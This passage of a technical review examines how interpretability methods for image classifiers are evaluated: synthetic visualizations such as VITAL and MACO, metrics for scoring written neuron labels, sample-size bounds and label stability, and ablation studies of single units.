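People found the ViT hardest to predict, but this isn't clear evidence that its visualizations were worse, because the statistical model used the same gap between networks for every condition, including the one without images. The units also came only from the output layer. Someone who recognizes a peacock in the visualization can pick the photograph that shows more of the peacock, and the word "peacock" might have helped just as much. The study had no condition that used words or photographs, so we can't tell whether a visualization explained the unit better or was just a more recognizable picture of its class.

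### VITAL copies the activations of photographs

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, makes an image whose activations in several layers resemble those of reference images, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. For a class unit, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

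Within each channel, VITAL sorts the activations from all positions by size and averages the sorted lists over the reference images. It then changes the synthetic image to reduce the squared differences between its own sorted list and this average. Suppose the average list for a channel that responds to beaks is 9, 1, 0 and 0. An image with three beaks might give 9, 9, 9 and 0, for an average squared difference of 36.25. An image with one beak in a different place could give 0, 0, 9 and 1, which matches exactly after sorting. The method therefore penalizes repeated fragments but not a change of position.

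This alone would also reproduce the background, such as the grass behind a bird. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit. The settings still depend on the architecture. For class units, Görgün and colleagues gave a weight of 100 to the final block of DenseNet-121, 10 to the first block of ConvNeXt and 0.1 to the final block of ViT-L/32, and mostly used 1 elsewhere.

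They then asked CLIP, which had played no part in making the images, to identify the class:

| Network | Photographs | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69% | 7% | 13% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 66% | 3% | 7% | 64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71% | 5% | 9% | 59% |
| ViT-L/16 | 65% | 2% | 4% | 68% |
| ViT-L/32 | 66% | 10% | 18% | 56% |

CLIP recognized VITAL's images far more often than those of the other methods, and on ViT-L/16 it recognized them more often than real photographs. This is strong evidence that the images show the class clearly, but weaker evidence about the unit. Adding 20 photographs of other classes to ResNet-50's references lowered CLIP's accuracy from 67% to 47%, while ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the images correctly. CLIP's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the reference photographs given to VITAL.

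MACO's scores also changed with its settings. Görgün and colleagues found its images easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but ResNet-50 classified only 2% of the larger ones correctly, compared with 29% of the smaller ones.

The clearest conflict between naturalness and faithfulness concerns the "agaric" class, a kind of mushroom. VITAL normally omits relevance scores for class units, and its image shows a whole mushroom. With the scores included, the image shows mainly the cap, without the stem. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and the network's actual reasoning.

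### VITAL on hidden units

For 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared activations for synthetic images with those for the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph from those 50. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL roughly matched the photographs, although it isn't designed to maximize activation. The other two methods' low scores are probably due partly to their settings, because Zimmermann and colleagues' longer searches always produced images at least as activating as the photographs, including for units in ResNet-50.

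In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images of hidden units as much closer to the units' top patches than MACO's images. This comparison favours VITAL by design, since VITAL builds its images from such patches. In a fairer part of the study, participants described images of class units in their own words. Their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer in meaning to the class names, but this again measures how recognizable the class is.

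A second study, with 42 people, repeated the test with covered photographs. For nine hidden units, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. The eight-answer gap between VITAL and MACO could easily be chance, and without a group that saw no visualizations, nobody can tell how much any of the methods helped. MACO's pilot suggests that people can very often guess correctly from the photographs alone.

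### Sampling many images instead of finding one

No method has become standard. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses plain gradient ascent, while *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize several neurons at once. For transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the photograph, patch and class that activate a feature most, rather than synthetic images.

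A newer proposal replaces the single best image with a sample of natural ones. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for the distribution of images that reaches a chosen average activation while differing as little as possible from natural images. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is how common an image is, s(x) is its activation, β sets the strength of the preference for high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

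Suppose that 2% of photographs show dogs and activate the hypothetical dog-and-carpet unit at 10, 8% show carpets and activate it at 4, and the rest give 0. With β = 0.2, the sample would contain about 12% dogs and 15% carpets. With β = 1, 99% would be dogs. A low β could reveal moderate responses that a search for the highest activation misses, though most of the sample would be images that don't activate the unit.

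In practice, a diffusion model (an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture) produces the samples, guided by the activation. The generator can add details that don't affect the unit's activation, and these are hard to tell from the details that do. For this reason, Fel and colleagues designed MACO without a learned image model. Some other diffusion methods introduce a further source of error by using text prompts, which lose anything words can't express. Zhou and colleagues avoid text prompts, but they tested their method on learned directions in DINOv3, a network trained without labels, so it has not been tested on the neurons of ImageNet classifiers.

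### Tests that could separate the two

Even the layer-by-layer similarity check gives higher scores to images that resemble photographs, and VITAL optimizes for something close to this resemblance. A better test would use units when researchers already know what they respond to. For example, researchers could add a small printed logo to every training photograph of one class, train a classifier, and confirm that adding or removing the logo changes the class score. A faithful visualization of that class should then show the logo, even if the rest of the image looks strange. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing such a false cue may require an unnatural image, which would score worse on their measures.

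For existing networks, researchers could test a visualization by editing the features it shows in photographs. If the "agaric" unit depends mainly on the cap, covering the cap should lower its activation much more than covering an equally large area of stem. The same edits would show whether VITAL's less natural mushroom is the more accurate one.

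## Testing written labels for units

A label such as "dog" is easier to check than a synthetic picture, because anyone can tell whether a new photograph shows a dog. If the label is right, the unit should be active on photographs of dogs and inactive on others. Researchers have measured how well labels match units' activity in many ways, mostly without justifying their choice. Several popular measures give nearly the same score to a correct label and one that is far too broad or too narrow.

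### How methods choose a label

Network Dissection compares units with concepts that people have outlined in images, so it can only use those concepts as labels. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes two later methods, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, which draw on much larger vocabularies.

MILAN's developers asked people to describe image regions in their own words and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit, the method takes the image regions M that activate it most and looks for the description s with the highest value of

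log p(s | M) − λ log p(s)

Here p(s | M) is the probability that a person describes these regions as s, p(s) is the probability that a person uses s for any unit at all, and λ sets the penalty on common descriptions. Suppose people call the regions "animal" with probability 0.4 and "dog" with probability 0.3, but use "animal" for 20% of all units and "dog" for 5%. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, "dog" scores 1.8 and "animal" scores 0.7.

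CLIP-Dissect labels units without using descriptions written by people. CLIP turns pictures and words into vectors, so it can estimate how well any word fits any photograph. CLIP-Dissect computes this fit for every photograph in the probing dataset and every word on a list, typically the 20,000 most common English words. It then labels the unit with the word that best fits the photographs that activate the unit most, again penalizing words that fit everything.

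Both methods focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly, so they would probably label the invented dog-and-carpet unit "dog". INVERT, a third method, uses the whole probing dataset but needs photographs with known classes. It picks the class whose photographs most reliably activate the unit more strongly than other photographs do.

### Two vectors and a metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that label tests from 19 studies have the same basic form. Each test uses a metric to compare the unit's activations on the probing images (the activation vector a) with numbers, usually 1 or 0, that indicate whether the label applies to each image (the concept vector c).

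Tests differ in their metric, their probing images and the source of the concept vector, which may be human raters, a labelled dataset, a model or an image generator. They also differ in whether each entry in the vector covers a whole image or one pixel. Network Dissection's score, for example, is the intersection over union (IoU) computed over pixels with human labels.

The choice of metric matters even in a small example. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets and is tested on six probing images, the first three of which activate it.

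| | Dog | Cat | Dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo | "Recall" | "Precision" | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Label "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Label "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Label "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Recall" here is the share of the activating images that show the concept, and "precision" is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the unit. These definitions treat the label as a predictor of the unit's activation, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. Gale and colleagues used the two names the other way round because they treated the unit as a classifier of images.

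Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", although half the animal images don't activate the unit. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, although each label misses some of the images that activate the unit. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all the other labels.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of the metrics. Both start with a unit and its correct or best available label. The missing-labels test randomly deletes about half of the 1s in the concept vector, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds 1s until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests.

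A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests. The researchers ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high when the right items are at the top of a ranking with few wrong ones among them. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 · IoU / (IoU + 1).

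The table gives the results on real units for 13 of the metrics. Its last column comes from a separate test on units whose function is known.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Separating right labels from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
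| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| "Precision" | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| "Recall" | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |
| Correlation on top and random images | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

AUC is the chance that the label fits a random activating image better than a random non-activating one. Inverse AUC, which INVERT uses, is the chance that a random image showing the concept activates the unit more than a random image without the concept.

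Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 50 photographs of hummingbirds in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000. Adding 50 unrelated photographs to the label lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. Accuracy falls only to 0.999, because the label still matches the unit on the other 49,950 photographs, and AUC falls only to 0.9995. Removing 25 hummingbirds from the original label also lowers IoU to 0.5, but inverse AUC stays above 0.999, because the 25 removed photographs are a tiny share of the almost 50,000 that now count as negatives.

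In the simulations, every metric except recall detected the extra labels when the unit was active on at least 10% of images. But many concepts, including each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, appear in fewer than 10% of images.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real superclasses instead of random additions and got almost the same results. Superclasses may be a more realistic model of a label that is too broad, since "animal" adds bears and monkeys to "pet", not arbitrary images. They also stress that passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but its score changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, even though the ranking of images by activation stays the same. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the average first.

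### Why the top photographs favour broad labels

In the most common human check, raters see the images that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection this way, with 15 image patches per unit. In the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues, this kind of check measures only "recall".

Raters in this kind of study never see images that fit the label but don't activate the unit, so they can't tell whether a label is too broad. If all 15 patches show terriers, "terrier", "dog", "animal" and "living thing" all fit. If one patch shows a fox instead, "animal" still fits all 15, but "dog" fits only 14. The 71% of labels that Bau and colleagues' raters accepted for AlexNet's last convolutional layer may therefore include an unknown number that are too broad.

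The forced-choice test has a similar weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues class it as a close relative of AUC, which failed the extra-labels test.

Researchers use these checks because they require few human judgements. For "recall", raters need to judge only the images that activate the unit, while most other metrics need a judgement on every image. One compromise is to show raters extra activating images and then correct for the oversampling.

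Suppose a unit is active on 2,500 of 50,000 photographs, and raters judge a sample of 100 photographs that activate it and 400 that don't. They find that "animal" fits all 100 activating photographs and 160 of the others, while "dog" fits 95 of the activating photographs and 28 of the others. On the activating photographs alone, "animal" is the better label. But each non-activating photograph in the sample represents about 119, so "animal" also fits roughly 19,000 photographs that don't activate the unit, compared with only 3,300 for "dog". The estimated intersection over union (IoU) is 0.12 for "animal" and 0.41 for "dog".

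Some studies calculate correlation on a mixture of top images and random ones without reweighting them, and the metric then fails both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 images of each kind in their experiments. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, doubling its labels changes the label of only about one random image in 1,000, so the 25 random images will usually include none of the errors.

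The sampling approach also works poorly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of photographs, raters would see it less than once, on average, among 400 inactive photographs.

### Units whose function is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric separates correct labels from incorrect ones, using final-layer units, whose classes are known, and a few other units of known function. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and ranked the pairs by score. The last column of the table above gives the AUPRC of this ranking, which is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guesses.

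Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. The five metrics that had passed both tests took the top five places, but the margin was small. "Precision" failed the missing-labels test and still scored 0.80, almost as high as IoU. Many of the incorrect labels were probably entirely wrong, like "pizza" for a unit that responds to terriers, and most metrics can reject such labels. The researchers also caution that final-layer units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

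IoU and F1 need a threshold above which the unit counts as active, a disadvantage that the two tests don't show. No single threshold suits every unit. The dog-and-carpet unit, for example, has an activation of 10 for dogs, which appear in 2% of photographs, and 4 for carpets, which appear in another 8%.

| Label | IoU if the top 2% count as active | IoU if the top 10% count as active | Correlation |
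|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| "carpet" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| "dog or carpet" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 |

At the stricter threshold, "dog" has a perfect IoU. Correlation is computed from the activations themselves, so it needs no threshold, and it is higher for the complete description than for "dog". But "dog" still scores fairly high, because the strongest activations account for much of the variation. A label can therefore have a high correlation even if it omits a second theme to which the unit responds only moderately.

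### Drawing the label

Free-form labels such as "red fruit on a table" are hard to test on existing photographs because no dataset has annotations for every such phrase. CoSy therefore uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to make 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation set.

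CoSy reports two scores. The first is an inverse AUC, the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The second is the difference between the unit's average activations on the generated pictures and on the controls, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the controls.

Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 when the label was the correct class, and between 0.44 and 0.49 when it was a random class. The networks also responded to generated pictures much as they did to photographs of the same class, but slightly more strongly. These results show that CoSy can reject an unrelated label, but not whether it can reject one that is nearly right.

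The researchers then compared labelling methods on 50 hidden units from a late layer of each network. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet, without labels | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
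| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN did little better than chance on CoSy. It often produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so a low score could result from a bad label or from the generator's failure to depict it. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels using the same kind of AUC that CoSy uses to grade them.

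In ResNet-18, all the methods scored lower in early layers than in late ones. This fits with the raters' low opinion of Network Dissection's labels in AlexNet's first layer, but early units may also respond to patterns that are hard to put into words or draw.

The lower scores for ViT-B/16 look like evidence that its units are harder to label. But the highest score a label can get depends on how often the unit is active. Imagine a unit with similar positive activations on a share q of the control photographs and none on the rest, and a perfect label for it. A generated picture beats every inactive control and about half of the active ones, so

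AUC = 1 − q/2

A perfect label scores 0.98 if the unit is active on 4% of the controls, but only 0.80 if it is active on 40%. Differences in how often units fire could therefore explain part of the gap between architectures. The DINO network is also a transformer, and CLIP-Dissect's labels scored as well on it as on ResNet-50.

### What generated images leave out

Oikarinen and colleagues object that a test like CoSy has an incomplete concept vector, because it counts the generated pictures as examples of the concept and all control photographs as counterexamples, even though some of the controls also show the concept. A metric sensitive to missing image labels would give correct written labels lower scores, so such tests have to use metrics that are insensitive to them. Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing-labels test, which means they favour written labels that are too narrow.

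For example, suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, and 12% of the control photographs show dogs. Generated pictures of dogs would give an AUC of about 0.94 by the formula above. Generated pictures of terriers would activate the unit just as strongly, so CoSy would score the labels "dog" and "terrier" equally.

One remedy is to use generated pictures only to measure what share of images of the concept activate the unit. Human raters can then judge what share of the activating photographs show the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares. In the example, all terriers activate the unit, but if only a fifth of the activating photographs show terriers, "terrier" gets an F1 of 0.33 and "dog" gets 1. Another remedy is to have a separate model estimate whether the concept appears in each control photograph.

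*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses both CoSy and correlation, which give very different impressions of the labels. Its labelling method, also called LINE, starts with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model proposes a new label based on the scores so far, and Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of it. The label's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels, and the method keeps the label with the highest score. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".

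The table shows each method's average CoSy AUC over 100 units, followed by the correlation. For the correlation, the researchers used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well the label fits each photograph in the validation set.

| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 |
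| ViT-B/16 | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that LINE's labels match the full range of activations. LINE's correlations are the highest, but they are tiny. A correlation of 0.081 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a unit's activation. The correlations may be low partly because SigLIP's scores are only a rough guide to whether a photograph shows what a label describes. Measuring the correlation for output units, whose labels are known, would show how large this effect is. Even so, an AUC of 0.97 doesn't mean that the label predicts how strongly the unit activates on ordinary photographs.

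LINE also searches for the label with the highest average activation, so the search does not favor labels that also describe moderate responses. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search may follow only one of a polysemantic unit's several themes.

CoSy's scores also depend on details of the test. LINE and CoSy use the same image generator. When the researchers gave LINE a different one, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of its rivals, and the correlations barely changed. CLIP-Dissect's AUC on ResNet-50 was 0.95 in the 2024 comparison by Kopf and colleagues, who had added the ImageNet class names to its word list, and 0.87 in this one by Zaigrajew and colleagues, who hadn't. The added names probably explain part of the difference.

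Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested labels more directly on a ResNet-50, with photographs from Places365. They used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph and leave the rest of the scene in place. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to almost zero. This is better evidence than a match on whole photographs, because it separates the effect of the train from that of the tracks and the station. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or added artefacts, and a few successful examples don't show how often the labels would pass this test.

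### How many photographs a label needs

All of these scores are estimates from a limited set of photographs. Yan and colleagues worked out how far these estimates can be from the values an unlimited supply of similar photographs would give.

For accuracy, the argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent yes-or-no results is likely to stray from its true value. With a single label, the error exceeds r with a probability of at most δ if r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). A labelling method compares many labels, though, and the more it compares, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. To cover m labels at once, Yan and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability among them:

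r = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

For 50,000 photographs (n), 1,000 candidate concepts (m) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is 10.6 and r is √(10.6 / 100,000), or about 0.01. Increasing the list to 20,000 concepts would raise r only to 0.012.

For the inverse AUC that INVERT and CoSy use, which Yan and colleagues call AUROC, the bound also depends on the share ρ of photographs that show the concept:

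r = √(ln(2m/δ) / [2ρ(1 − ρ)n])

If the concept appears in 0.1% of the photographs, only 50 of the 50,000 show it. The denominator then falls from 100,000 to about 100, and the bound rises to 0.33. Adding more photographs without the concept hardly lowers the bound.

| Metric | Photographs that limit the estimate | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all 50,000 | 0.01 |
| IoU | about 2,500 on which the unit is active or the concept appears | 0.05 |
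| Share of the concept's photographs that activate the unit | 50 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 50 | 0.33 |

(The IoU row assumes that the unit counts as active on 5% of photographs.)

The chosen label's score could be too high by r and the best label's too low by r, so the theorem guarantees only that the chosen label is within 2r of the best. For AUROC, 2r is 0.65. A useless label scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out choosing a useless label. Reducing the bound to 0.05 for a concept this rare would take about 2.1 million photographs, more than ImageNet's entire training set.

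The small bound for accuracy isn't much more useful. If a unit is active on 5% of photographs, any label that applies to 0.1% of all photographs has an accuracy between 0.949 and 0.951. The best and worst of these labels differ by only 0.002, a tenth of the 0.02 gap that the guarantee allows.

These bounds describe the worst case, and real errors can be much smaller. Yan and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for a common concept and for one with a frequency of 0.1%. AUROC converged faster than IoU for the common concept but much more slowly for the rare one. On real output units of a ResNet-50, AUROC did considerably better than in their other simulations. They suggest this is because training makes those units especially good at separating their own class from the rest. Hidden units may not separate concepts as well.

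### Whether a label survives a new sample

The bounds apply to scores, but people mostly want to know whether the label would change. In an informal comparison, Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 probing photographs. The labels changed with the number of photographs. One unit's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". They judged that the labels fitted better with more photographs.

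Their bootstrap method measures such changes without new photographs, because each of its 100 redraws leaves out about 37% of the original ones. The network has to process each photograph only once, so the redraws added only about 30% to the running time for CLIP-Dissect on a ConvNeXt.

The next table compares three architectures. The first number is the share of runs in which a unit received its most frequent label, and the second is the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

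| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% / 3.11 | 79.2% / 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% / 5.93 | 91.3% / 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% / 5.61 | 27.8% / 6.99 |

Even on ResNet-50, between a fifth and a third of the runs gave a label other than the most frequent one. Someone who ran the method only once would have had a substantial chance of reporting a different label with a slightly different sample. Some of these changes are harmless, since the count treats a change from "slogan" to "signage" the same as a change from "slogan" to "python".

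Network Dissection was the steadier method on the ViT but by far the less steady one on ConvNeXt, so neither method is more stable in general. High stability also doesn't prove that the labels are good. A ViT has no ordinary activation maps, so the researchers made them by placing each patch's value back at its position in the image. On such coarse maps, a concept that covers large areas in many images could be chosen in nearly every run without describing the unit well. On ConvNeXt, several labels may have scored so similarly that small changes in the sample affected which one ranked first.

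Yan and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the set of labels kept from the 100 runs contains the right one. It assumes that the right label is on the candidate list and would beat every other by a fixed margin given unlimited photographs. If the labels in the set won 95 of the 100 runs, any label outside it won at most five. If the runs were independent, a label with even a 10% chance of winning each one would win five or fewer only about 6% of the time.

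But the runs lack the independence this argument requires, because they all redraw from the same photographs. If those photographs happen to favour a wrong label, most of the 100 runs will too. The published formula also swaps the probabilities of success and failure between the theorem and its proof. The sets are therefore more useful for measuring how much a label depends on the sample than for guaranteeing that the right label is among the candidates.

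A different collection of photographs is a harder test of a label than a new sample from the same collection, which can't include carpets if the collection has none. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 language-model study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. They attribute the mismatch partly to that study's use of only the most activating inputs, and recommend confirming labels on several datasets.

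## Switching units off

A label can predict exactly when a unit fires without showing how the unit affects classification. Later layers may not use the unit's activation, may use it as evidence against a class, or may get the same information from similar units. Ablation switches the unit off to test whether it affects classification.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most specifically to one class are also the ones a network needs most. They measured this with the class-selectivity index:

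selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

This is CCMAS from the AlexNet dispute. It compares the unit's response to the class that excites it most (max) with its response to all the other classes (−max). It runs from 0 to 1 and measures selectivity for individual classes, not broader concepts. A perfect dog detector that gave 10 for each of 118 dog breeds and 0 for everything else would score only 0.79, because its responses to the other 117 breeds lower the score.

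The study used a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers switched off more and more units in random order, a procedure called cumulative ablation, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Networks that had memorized images with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. A good classifier evidently depends less on any one unit, so we should expect most single ablations to have small effects.

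Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the negative relationship came mostly from early layers. In the ImageNet ResNet, selective units were no more important than unselective ones. The researchers concluded that explaining networks through highly selective units, or through the images that excite units most, may be misleading. They did not measure selectivity for features such as wheels or curves, and left open whether the result would extend to those.

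Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that whether class-selective channels matter more than others depends on depth. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet and removed channels from each of the four modules, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Random removal did more damage in the first three modules, but removing the selective channels did more in the last, which feeds the class scores. Morcos and colleagues had seen no relationship between selectivity and importance in their ResNet's later layers, possibly because they tested this by removing one channel at a time, and other channels can make up for the loss of one.

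### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on one class. Suppose a network gets 70% of photographs right in each of 1,000 classes, with 50 test photographs per class. Ablating a unit lowers one class to 40%, a loss of 30 points or 15 photographs. The mean is now

(999 × 70 + 40) / 1,000 = 69.97%

so overall accuracy has fallen by 0.03 points. If 15 other classes each gained a single photograph, it wouldn't change at all.

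In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how much switching off a unit lowered accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on both ImageNet and the scene collection Places, and reported most of their detailed results for the scene-trained AlexNet. Switching off one of its conv5 units, which responded to beds, lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, accuracy on at least one scene class fell by over 10 points. In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, switching off a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy most on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle".

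These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. In the scene-trained AlexNet, switching off a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

Picking out the worst-hit class exaggerates the effect, since some class will do badly by chance, and one photograph in ImageNet's validation set changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and ablated the resulting directions instead of units. The worst-hit class then lost less accuracy, in both AlexNet and ResNet-18, so chance alone can't explain the damage from ablating units.

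They also tested whether a unit's match with human concepts predicts its effect. Using three scene-trained AlexNets, they fitted a simple model to predict from a conv5 unit's Network Dissection scores which class would suffer most if the unit were ablated. On two further AlexNets, the model was right for 38.7% of units, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. A unit's concept matches are therefore informative about what it does. But the model used scores for all 1,198 concepts, far more information than a single label provides, and was still wrong for most units.

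Bau and colleagues switched off groups of units in their VGG-16, which was also trained on scenes. For each class, they used training photographs to rank the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much switching off each one reduced accuracy on that class. They then measured the effect of switching off groups of units on new photographs. The table gives their results for "ski resort". The middle column is balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, for which guessing gives 50%.

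| Units set to zero | "Ski resort" against other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes behaved similarly. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

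The 20 units also matter for scenes other than ski resorts. The loss of 0.7 points in overall accuracy adds up to about 250 points over 365 classes. Ski resorts could account for at most 100 of those, if accuracy on them fell from 100% to zero, so the rest of the loss must fall on other scenes. This fits another of the study's findings, that the units that best match concepts tend to be important to many classes.

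The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels all make sense, but Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards, when it is easy to find a connection. A harder test would be to pick a unit labelled "snow", write down which classes the network should get worse at recognising without it, and only then ablate it.

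### Training against selectivity

Ablation shows how a finished network copes without a unit it was trained to have. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (average selectivity)

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. A negative α also penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The average covers all convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective.

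In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With a stronger penalty, which reduced selectivity to 0.12, accuracy was back at its original level, and it fell further as the penalty increased. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 could lose more than half of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered the networks' accuracy, to about 25% in the ResNet-18 when the reward was strong.

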